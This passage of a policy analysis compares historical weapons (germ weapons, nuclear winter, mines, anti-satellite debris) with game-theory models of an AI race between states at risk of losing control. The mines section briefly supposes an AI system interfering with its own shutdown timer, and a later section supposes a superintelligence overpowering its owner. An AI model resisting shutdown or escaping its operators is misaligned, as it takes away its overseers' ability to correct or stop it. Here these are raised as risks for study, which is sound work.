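The renunciation led quickly to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and possession of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then enlarged its own programme. It built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that did weapons work under the cover of civilian medicine and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The programme made weapons from smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person, so the danger that Tucker dismissed for the American arsenal was real for the Soviet one.

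In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Meselson led an investigation there after the Cold War, and in 1994 he and his colleagues reported in *Science* that at least 66 people had died. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The toll was limited because anthrax does not spread from person to person, and a similar leak of smallpox, which does, could have been far worse.

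Soviet leaders now had proof of the danger that no American president ever had, since their own weapon had killed their own citizens in peacetime, but they continued the programme. They blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, until Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the leak happened after technicians removed a clogged filter and did not replace it. By his account, the government responded by moving anthrax production to a remote town in Kazakhstan, where he developed a stronger strain. Alibek had an interest in making his work sound impressive, but other histories of the programme agree that it continued after the leak.

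Suspicion of the United States may explain some of this. Wampler suggests that the CIA's hidden stock and the loose boundary between defensive and offensive research led Soviet officials to believe the Americans had never stopped. A government that believes a rival has a weapon will accept considerable danger to match it, especially if the people in danger do not know about the programme and cannot object.

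The treaty gave the Soviet Union little reason to fear exposure. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had warned in 1969 that the British draft provided for no on-site checks and that American intelligence alone could not detect violations. The final treaty had no inspectors either. In the book that Tucker was reviewing, Ed Regis called Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union and some other parties broke the treaty by continuing their offensive programmes. Tucker thought that too harsh and argued that more states would probably have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. His argument is plausible but hard to test.

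The United States and the Soviet Union had similar biological weapons, and the Soviet Union kept its own even though they had done more harm at home. The United States probably gave its weapons up because it had a better weapon for every task it could think of, and it was glad to discourage other countries from adopting a cheap substitute.

### Nuclear winter

The nuclear winter debate is the closest precedent for AI, because scientists used theory and models to warn a defence ministry that its most valued weapon might ruin the country that owned it. The danger was also shared, since smoke from burning cities would spread around the hemisphere no matter who started the fires.

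*Nuclear Winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983 by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, described how a nuclear war could cool the Earth's surface. Nuclear explosions over cities would start enormous fires, and the smoke would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere. Less sunlight would reach the ground, which would keep losing heat to space. Sunlight would also warm the smoke and lift it above the level where rain could wash it out. For exchanges of several thousand megatons, the team calculated that light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. As little as 100 megatons exploded over cities, about one per cent of the world's arsenals at the time, might be enough to cause months of frost.

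Sagan, an astronomer and the best known of the five, argued in Foreign Affairs that winter that a large first strike might destroy the country that launched it even if the victim never fired back. That would undercut the main reason to strike first, which is to avoid retaliation. He called for both sides to cut their arsenals below the level that could set off the cooling, which he put at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.

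The calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not represent winds or the heat that continents receive from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported results from a three-dimensional model. The cooling was much milder, closer to autumn than to winter, and they considered the most apocalyptic conclusions very unlikely. They still thought that climate disruption could gravely harm countries far from the fighting.

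#### What the Pentagon concluded

Congress required the Defense Department to report on the subject, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, submitted *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* in March 1985. The department accepted the scientists' argument that enough smoke would damage the climate if it rose high enough and stayed there long enough, and it supported further research. It also stressed, fairly, that nobody knew how much would burn, how much smoke would rise, or how long it would stay up.

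It then argued that the finding confirmed existing policy, and nothing in the report required the department to give up a weapon it wanted. If nuclear war was even worse than people had supposed, the argument went, deterring it mattered more, and deterrence required modern forces. More accurate weapons could do the same job with smaller explosions, and so with less fire. Missile defence, which President Ronald Reagan had proposed two years earlier, might stop warheads before they started any fires. Negotiated reductions, which the administration said it was already seeking, would help too.

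Some of this reasoning is hard to fault. The department valued nuclear weapons mainly for preventing war, and a weapon can do that even if firing it would be a disaster for everyone. American planners already expected Soviet retaliation to devastate the country, so a further disaster changed their estimate less than an outsider might expect. But a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, and the department said little about this weakness. The report was also a public document for a sceptical Congress, and it does not show whether the finding affected secret war plans.

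The episode suggests that a defence ministry may accept evidence that a weapon endangers its owner without valuing the weapon less. The Pentagon accepted that the danger was possible and treated it as a reason to buy improved versions. A ministry that heard similar evidence about AI could easily do the same, and ask for more money for AI systems that it expected to control better.

Soviet leaders may have reacted more strongly. Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that American and Russian scientists' work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him to seek disarmament. He was speaking long afterwards, and he had other strong reasons to want smaller arsenals, including the cost of the arms race and the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. His testimony still suggests that such evidence can influence a political leader who already wants to end an arms race, even if it doesn't change the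 defence ministry's budget.

#### The science since then

Later models revived the theory but did not settle it. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to study a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. In the model, average global temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C, and much of the cooling lasted for a decade. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan. They found a much milder effect because little of the soot rose high enough to last. Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel on the ground.

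In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report requested by Congress, the US National Academies traced the effects of a nuclear war from the choice of targets through fire, smoke and climate to crops and societies. They found large gaps in knowledge at several of these stages. The gaps about fires are among the largest. The outcome depends heavily on how much of a modern city would burn and how high the soot would rise, and no full-scale experiment is possible. The Academies recommended better data and systematic comparison of the models, and did not settle on a single forecast.

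So the central claim of 1983 is neither proven nor refuted after four decades. This suggests that the evidence on AI may also not become conclusive in time to influence purchases. Some governments have also shown little interest in settling the nuclear question. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, Britain, France and Russia, all nuclear powers, voted against it.

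### Mines

Once a mine is laid, its owner no longer controls it, and it can sink the owner's ships as well as the enemy's. In February 1904, days into the Russo-Japanese War, the Russian minelayer Yenisei struck one of its own mines near Port Arthur and sank. The cruiser Boyarin went to investigate, hit another mine, and was also lost. Mines that broke loose from their moorings drifted into shipping lanes and kept killing people after the war ended. China, which had stayed neutral, told a conference at The Hague in 1907 that these mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

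The conference also adopted a convention on naval mines that explicitly mentions loss of control. It bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break free. Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet in the world, wanted a complete ban on unanchored mines, but Germany and others did not want to lose a cheap defence against a stronger navy. States therefore agreed to make mines safer rather than give them up. Governments whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised only to convert them as soon as possible. Both sides then laid mines on an enormous scale in the First World War.

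The obvious equivalent for AI would be a rule that a system must shut down once its operators lose contact with it. That could work well for a drone, but it would be less reliable for a system that could interfere with its own timer, a problem that never arose with mines.

#### The military case against land mines

Anti-personnel mines, which go off when a person steps on them or touches a wire, endangered their users in many ways. In 1967, Australian forces in Vietnam laid a barrier of more than 20,000 mines in Phuoc Tuy province but could not guard its whole length. Viet Cong fighters learned to lift the mines, took thousands of them, and planted them where Australians would walk. The mines killed dozens of Australian soldiers over the following years.

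For *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer, to examine 26 conflicts since 1940, and asked officers from several countries to review his conclusions. He found no case in which anti-personnel mines had decided the outcome of a war. Armies are supposed to map, mark and watch their minefields and cover them with gunfire, but Blagden found that this work is slow, expensive and dangerous, and that troops under pressure seldom do it properly. When they neglect it, the mines injure their own side and restrict its movements.

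The ICRC was campaigning for a ban, so it had a stake in the answer. Few weapons decide wars, and a weapon can be useful without doing so. But officers with no such stake had reached similar views. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, urged President Bill Clinton in an open letter to support a ban and called it militarily responsible. Congress's audit office later found that some American commanders in that war had been reluctant to use mines for fear of killing their own troops and slowing their advance.

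Anti-personnel mines are probably the best example of campaigners succeeding with the argument that a weapon endangers its users. Soldiers supplied evidence that mines hurt the troops who used them, other soldiers confirmed it, and in 1997 governments agreed on a treaty in Ottawa that more than 160 states have joined. But the treaty owed at least as much to horror that mines maimed civilians, many of them children, long after the fighting ended. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. American officials wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea, and the United States relied on versions that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

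#### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The treaty lost five European members within a few months. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland announced the same intention in April. Withdrawal takes six months, and it took effect for the three Baltic states on 27 December 2025, for Finland on 10 January 2026 and for Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine, already at war, announced in mid-2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow withdrawal during an armed conflict.

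The ministers said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to use every available means of defence. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. The ministers had concluded that the danger to the troops who lay mines was worth accepting, and they could hold that view even if mines had become no safer for those troops and Blagden had read the record correctly.

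Dense Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which is some evidence that mines are valuable in defence. But those fields mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa treaty never banned, and Russian artillery and drones also protected the fields. It is therefore difficult to say how much the anti-personnel mines contributed. Norway, which also borders Russia, considered the same war and stayed in the treaty.

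Many states can therefore sincerely believe that a weapon has little value, and even write that belief into law, while the belief still depends on the threats they face at the time. European states gave up mines when a land war seemed remote, and some reversed that decision once war no longer seemed remote.

### Satellite debris

The United States had an early warning that weapons in space can hurt their owner. In July 1962 it exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion left a belt of radiation around the Earth that damaged or disabled perhaps a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including several American ones. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water, mainly because the public was alarmed about fallout.

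Debris causes the same problem more slowly. A missile that strikes a satellite breaks it into thousands of fragments, which travel at several kilometres a second and can wreck any spacecraft they hit. On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, one of its own dead satellites, and created more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their docked capsules in case they had to leave. Russia's defence ministry said the fragments posed no threat. Two months later Chinese officials reported that one had passed within about 15 metres of a Chinese research satellite.

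Radar stations can count and track the fragments, so the evidence for this danger doesn't depend on a disputed model. Russian commanders presumably knew roughly what would happen, because China's 2007 test had produced an even larger cloud of debris. They went ahead with their test even though their own cosmonauts were in a nearby orbit.

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground. The promise does not cover building such missiles, fielding them, firing them in a war, or testing them against an empty point in space. The United States gave up very little, since it had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could hit a satellite. It stood to gain a good deal if others followed, because its forces depend on satellites more than any other country's do.

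In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India, which had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained. Of the four countries that had carried out such a test, only the United States supported the resolution. Russia and China objected that it did not restrict the weapons themselves and that it favored a country that had finished its testing. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, so each side wanted to ban what the other had more use for. The United States rejects that treaty because it considers it impossible to verify and because it does not cover ground-based missiles.

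If American officials are right, shared danger has not made Russia more cautious. They said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which could damage satellites across today's crowded low orbits, as Starfish Prime did in 1962. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Such a weapon would also endanger Russian and Chinese satellites, but it might still appeal to a country with fewer satellites to lose than its enemy. A state that was falling behind in AI could accept the risk of losing control of its systems for a similar reason.

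### The cases compared

In most of these cases, the owner knew about the danger and kept the weapon, usually after changing it or how it was used. The states that renounced weapons thought they had other ways to achieve the same goals.

| Weapon | Danger to the owner | Who showed it | How the military judged it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, United States | Disease might spread beyond the target | Scientists and government advisers; test results pointed both ways | Civilian defence officials saw little use for them; the Joint Chiefs probably disagreed | Renunciation in 1969 |
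| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Leaks, including one that killed at least 66 people | The Sverdlovsk accident | Worth keeping | Concealment, a move to a remote site, continued production |
| Nuclear weapons | Smoke could ruin the attacker's own climate | Independent scientists using models | The Pentagon accepted the possibility but kept its high estimate | Existing policy continued, with a new argument for accuracy and missile defence |
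| Naval mines | Drifting mines sink the owner's ships and neutral ones | Losses in the Russo-Japanese War | Too useful to ban | Repair, through the 1907 rule |
| Anti-personnel mines | Injuries to the owner's troops and limits on their movement | Soldiers' experience and the ICRC study | Many officers saw limited value; some governments changed their minds after 2022 | Renunciation by most states, which five reversed in 2025–26 |
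| Anti-satellite missiles | Debris threatens everyone's satellites | Radar tracking after tests | Worth keeping, though the United States no longer needed destructive tests | An American halt to destructive tests in 2022; Russia and China opposed the UN resolution |

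## Theory: would a rational state hold back?

Most owners of dangerous weapons kept them, but that does not show whether keeping them was sensible. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to study what a self-interested state should do if it fully believes that advanced AI might escape its control. Researchers have published several models of this choice since 2024, and some of them contradict each other. The state's best choice depends less on the size of the disaster than on what it expects its rival to do and whether its own restraint would make the disaster less likely.

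### A worked example

In this example, two states can each race to build superintelligence or pause. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them. Winning is worth 1 to a state, the status quo 0.5, and domination by the rival 0. If an attempt fails because the builder loses control, the result is worth −C. At C = 1, failure is as far below domination as winning is above it. C rises with evidence that losing control would be worse than people had thought. An attempt fails with probability 0.2, and if both states race, they are equally likely to get there first.

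If its rival pauses, a state that also pauses keeps the status quo, worth 0.5. If it races instead, it wins with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, so its average payoff is 0.8 − 0.2C, where C is the loss from failure. Racing is better than pausing only if C is below 1.5.

If the rival races, whether a state should pause depends on who suffers from a failure. Suppose a failure harms only the state that caused it, as when gas drifts back onto the army that released it. A state that pauses gets 0 if the rival succeeds and keeps the status quo if the rival fails, so pausing is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A state that races comes first half the time, which is worth 0.8 − 0.2C, and second the other half, which is worth 0.1, the same as pausing. Racing is therefore worth 0.45 − 0.1C on average, which is better than pausing if C is below 3.5.

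If the harm is shared, the pausing state also loses C from the rival's failure, so pausing is worth −0.2C. Racing is worth 0.8 − 0.2C if the state gets there first and −0.2C if it comes second, an average of 0.4 − 0.2C. The 0.2C cancels when the two options are compared, so racing is better by 0.4 however harmful a failure would be, even if it caused human extinction.

That calculation assumes only the winner of the coin flip makes an attempt. Suppose instead that both racers make attempts and either failure ruins both. Both attempts succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of ruin is 0.36. Racing is worth 0.64 × 0.5 − 0.36C, or 0.32 − 0.36C, while pausing is still worth −0.2C because only the rival makes an attempt. Racing is better than pausing only if C is below 2.

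| Harm from a failure | Racing against a rival who pauses pays if | Racing against a rival who races pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Private | C is below 1.5 | C is below 3.5 |
| Shared, one attempt | C is below 1.5 | always |
| Shared, both make attempts | C is below 1.5 | C is below 2 |

Below 1.5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma in all three cases. Just above 1.5, they are in a trust dilemma, where each should do whatever it expects the other to do. With private harm, the trust dilemma ends at 3.5, because above that value a state should pause even if its rival races. With shared harm from a single attempt, the trust dilemma continues at every value above 1.5.

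C cancels out because the state's entry into the race leaves the chance of disaster at 0.2. When joining raises that chance to 0.36, C counts again. This seems to me the most useful point in the example, because it identifies the kind of evidence that could change a government's mind. If a government is sure that its rival will race, evidence that its own project would add to the danger is more useful to it than evidence that AI could be catastrophic.

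Evidence that failure is more likely, rather than more harmful, reduces the gain from racing even in the case where the harm from failure cancels out. If the probability of failure is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the gain from racing against a rival that also races falls from 0.4 to 0.25, because the prize is harder to win. But the gain stays above zero unless failure is certain.

Real governments are seldom sure what a rival will do, and this uncertainty makes C, the severity of the disaster, relevant again. With shared harm and one attempt, pausing is better than racing by 0.2C − 0.3 if the rival pauses and worse by 0.4 if the rival races. At C = 3, a state should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to pause. At C = 10, the threshold falls to 19 per cent. The worse the disaster, the less confident a state must be that its rival will pause, though it always needs some confidence.

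### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They accept the assumptions of those who favour racing and examine what else follows from them. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

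They find three dangers. A rival that sees the project coming might attack before it is finished. The builder might lose control of the system. And if the builder keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country. All three are reasons to prefer mutual restraint, so the dilemma could remain even if engineers solved the control problem.

Their payoffs are as follows, with the state's own payoff first in each pair. (Katzke and Futerman print the two mixed cells in the opposite order, but only this order fits their text.)

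| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Katzke and Futerman's example, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the state thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This explains why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still work. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the structure of the game, and the threshold is low entirely because the gap between 10 and 2 is large.

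They also give an example in which a rational state builds the dangerous system. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because the risk is lower.

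Treating extinction as no worse than defeat means setting C at zero in the worked example, and a government that thought extinction much worse might well decide differently. The example also holds the chance of a Chinese project fixed at 20 per cent. If an agreement with inspections cut that chance to 5 per cent, a government with the same values would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman do not expect this to work for military AI in general, because inspectors could hardly tell it from civilian AI and would learn too many secrets by trying. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to detect, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that detection could become harder if developers learn to spread the work over many sites or to do it with far less computing power.

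### A race already under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) reaches by far the gloomiest conclusion. Tan, a finance scholar, models two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. In the simplest version, the first to deploy takes the whole prize, worth V. The project costs I, the system stays under control with probability π, and a catastrophe causes a loss of D.

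The state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other state can expect −(1 − π)D, because it shares the risk of catastrophe but gets none of the prize. Going first is therefore better if πV is greater than I, regardless of D. A state that asked only whether the project was worth doing at all would want πV to exceed I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by it.

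For example, if I is 1 and π is 0.8, a state that fears coming second will deploy once the prize exceeds 1.25. Yet deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 3.75 when D is 10, or 26.25 when D is 100. Raising D raises the prize needed to justify deployment but not the prize at which a fearful state deploys, so a greater catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states act against their own interests.

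Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A state that declines to deploy AGI isn't protected this way, because its rival's system can still ruin it.

It follows that smaller disasters will not stop the race, which weakens the argument from gas to AI. In Tan's model, such disasters raise estimates of D, but D does not affect the decision. Many people hope that a "warning shot", such as a market crash caused by trading software or a power failure in hospitals, would frighten governments into cooperating. It would help only if it were severe enough to make them change the payoffs, for example by imposing penalties or sharing the prize.

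There are two reasons not to treat the result as conclusive. First, a warning shot might also lower estimates of π. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize would have to exceed 2.5 instead of 1.25 to make going first worthwhile, so evidence that control often fails would slow the race somewhat. Second, and more importantly, Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first, but leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Inside the suicide region, deploying is by definition worse than doing nothing, so a state confident that its rival would never deploy should not deploy either.

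*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a RAND Corporation report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, does include that case. As Tan summarises it, the report starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that safe development by both sides becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes states deciding whether to begin a race, while his own describes states already in one. That seems right but incomplete, because whether a race can still be stopped depends on what each side believes about the other, and those beliefs can change after the race has started.

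Tan proposes two remedies that would change the payoffs directly. The first is to make each developer deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. Deployment would then carry some private harm again, making AI a little more like gas. To correct the incentive fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay, and it is hard to see who would collect it from a superpower. The second remedy is to promise the loser a share of the winnings, so that with an even split neither side gains by going first.

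### Pausing without dropping out

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a moratorium, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. However, the appendix sets out the mathematics, so readers can check the result.

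Roussel and colleagues' result depends on four variables. The capability gap is how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the more capable state wins. A racing state accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a pausing state accepts none. They assumed the 15 per cent figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

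Depending on these values, the game settles into one of four outcomes:

- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause, whatever each expects of the other.
- *Preemption*: both race.
- *Trust*: both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for C when two evenly matched states are in a winner-take-all race and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they plot. Above about 1.6, a mutual pause is stable, and above about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a burst of speed is then less likely to decide the race.

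In this model, a large enough shared catastrophe deters a state from racing even when its rival races, contrary to Tan's claim. A state that pauses can still finish first. When the two are evenly matched, it has about an 18 per cent chance of doing so, and if it does, the catastrophe does not happen. Pausing therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe, so C no longer cancels out.

The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a ban. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A treaty under which nobody builds it would give up that prize, and a pause that only reduced the danger would be worth less than one that removed it. Either change to the model would probably make restraint harder to justify than Roussel and colleagues suggest.

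The model is more convincing about unequal rivals. If one state has a lead that makes it 88 per cent likely to win when both behave alike, then by the same formulas it should pause once C passes about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard, however, will keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6.

### Watching the rival

In the models so far, each state makes one decision. In practice, governments and companies can watch each other and respond, and two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine what difference this makes. They write about companies competing for profit but suggest the results may also apply to the United States and China.

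In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each advance by the leading firm brings some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both stop, no new risk arises and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm gains by continuing as long as the next advance would raise its profits by a larger proportion than the risk of losing them all.

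If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite time. A firm that stops then knows its rival will notice and will prefer to stop too, since the rival would be alone and facing the same risk. The higher the risk, the earlier that time comes. In one of the paper's examples, a starting risk of 0.2 gives a latest stopping time of about 3.5 units. Doubling the risk cuts this to about 1.7, and at four times the risk neither firm starts.

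Slow detection can undo all of this. A firm that stops unnoticed falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would change alone) in which both firms race until disaster comes. If each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because a firm that expects to notice quickly when its rival stops has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

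Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again, and add safety research that improves at a steady rate. Disaster threatens only when the most capable system is ahead of what that research can handle. Firms can race or "pace", which means keeping the most capable system level with safety. The outcome depends on the danger of racing:

- At low danger, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
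- At middling danger, both are stable, so the firms may end up in either.
- At high danger, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The boundaries depend on how much a firm gains from its own progress, how much it loses from its rival's, and how fast safety improves. In one example, safety research moves at half the top speed of development, and the boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1.0 on the scale of danger. At nine-tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms that slow down to match it give up less growth.

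Two features of the pacing strategy would trouble a defence ministry. The leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, and then the two advance together. The strategy also becomes fragile when firms hide what they have built. A firm that races in secret gains a lead proportional to the time it goes undetected, and when the danger is moderate, a long enough delay in detection makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Armed forces are unlikely to welcome a rival's evaluators or to publish their own evaluators' findings.

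### Why the models disagree

The disagreement comes mostly from what each model assumes about a state that holds back while its rival races.

| Model | What restraint does when the rival races | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Leaves the state at the rival's mercy | Makes mutual restraint more attractive and lowers the trust it needs |
| Tan | Changes nothing about the danger | Has no effect on the decision to go first |
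| Roussel and colleagues | Leaves some chance of a safe win | Eventually makes pausing best whatever the rival does |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Leads the rival to stop once it notices | Brings the stopping point forward, if detection is quick |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Lets the rival catch up, after which both may slow down | Makes pacing stable, and at high danger rules out permanent racing |

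Tan's assumption best fits the last weeks of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nothing will stop it. It fits the preceding years badly, because a state's choices then affect both the chance of disaster and the rival's behaviour. Two hurried projects probably create more danger than one, and each side spends partly in response to the other. During those years, evidence of danger can encourage some restraint.

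In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms earn steady profits throughout, and the firm that is behind earns less but never loses everything. This assumption suits companies better than states that fear conquest. The difference affects what the models imply about monitoring, which mostly helps in Fudenberg and Koh's. Tan agrees that monitoring calms the early stages, but thinks a state may rush out an unsafe system of its own if it sees its rival nearing the finish. Both could be right about different stages of the same race, in which case inspections would need to begin early.

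### How decisive would the advantage be?

Arguments for racing to build superintelligence depend on it giving its owner a very large advantage. Katzke and Futerman answer that the capabilities that would make superintelligence decisive would also make losing control of it catastrophic, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. They add that a decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, and that rapid progress would leave engineers the least time to work out how to control each new system. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is likelier and worse if the assumption behind racing is true.

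The argument is strong against anyone who stresses the prize and ignores the danger. It doesn't by itself show that a state should hold back, because the prize and the danger grow together and the balance could go either way. If the rival is certain to race, the argument is also subject to Tan's cancellation.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would let a state dominate the losers completely, and they argue that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability. If they are right, coming second is less bad. If it is worth 0.4 in the worked example instead of 0, the gain from racing against a rival that also races, with shared harm and one attempt, falls from 0.4 to 0.24. At C = 3, the trust needed for a pause falls from 57 to 44 per cent.

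However, if AI is too weak to overpower a nuclear-armed rival, it may also be too weak to ruin the world when control fails. The systems that armies are likely to buy soon, such as software that plans logistics or picks out targets, offer a smaller advantage, and most of the harm from a failure would fall on the army using them. An army could therefore refuse an unreliable system without waiting for a treaty.

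### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws the more aggressive conclusion that every major power has a reason to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. It argues that a rival's project threatens a state whether it succeeds or fails, because success would bring domination and failure could bring a catastrophe that crosses borders. Sabotage would start with spying and cyberattacks on the training of new systems and extend, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that the threat will deter states from making the attempt.

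A state that holds back can still try to sabotage a rival that doesn't. In the worked example with shared harm, one attempt and C = 3, suppose a pausing state has a 50% chance of stopping its rival's project, at no loss to itself, and so preserving the status quo. Pausing against a racer is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.05, which is better than the −0.2 from racing, so the state should pause. Without sabotage, pausing would be worth −0.6 and the state should race.

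"At no cost" is a generous assumption. Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks among the dangers of a race, because a limited strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start a general war. The threat also works only if a rival can tell when a project has gone too far and can damage it. A government might respond by hiding or burying its computers, which would make it harder to carry out the inspections that every other proposal needs. If a failed bid only returned both sides to where they started, an ambitious state would lose little by trying again. The threat therefore deters only if a state that is caught is punished severely, and severe punishments are the most likely to escalate.

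### The case for racing

The best argument for racing starts from the premise that superintelligence is dangerous. If somebody is going to build it, it should be the most careful developer, and a state with a comfortable lead can give up some of that lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The same year Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for slowing the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up.

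The argument holds if its premises are true. Suppose that in the worked example a state's own attempt fails with probability 0.1 and its rival's with probability 0.3. With shared harm and one attempt, racing against a racer is worth 0.45 − 0.2C and pausing is worth −0.3C. Racing is better by 0.45 + 0.1C, so a worse disaster now strengthens the case for racing. Tan derives the same effect and calls it the "saviour premium". The people most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry if they think they are safer than their rivals.

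Both sides can believe this at once, but at most one can be right. Racing also shrinks the lead that was supposed to give a state time to be careful. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival with a good chance of winning has less reason to attack, so a race may have to be close to stay peaceful, and in a close race neither side can slow down without risking falling behind. A leader far enough ahead to be careful may provoke its rival to attack.

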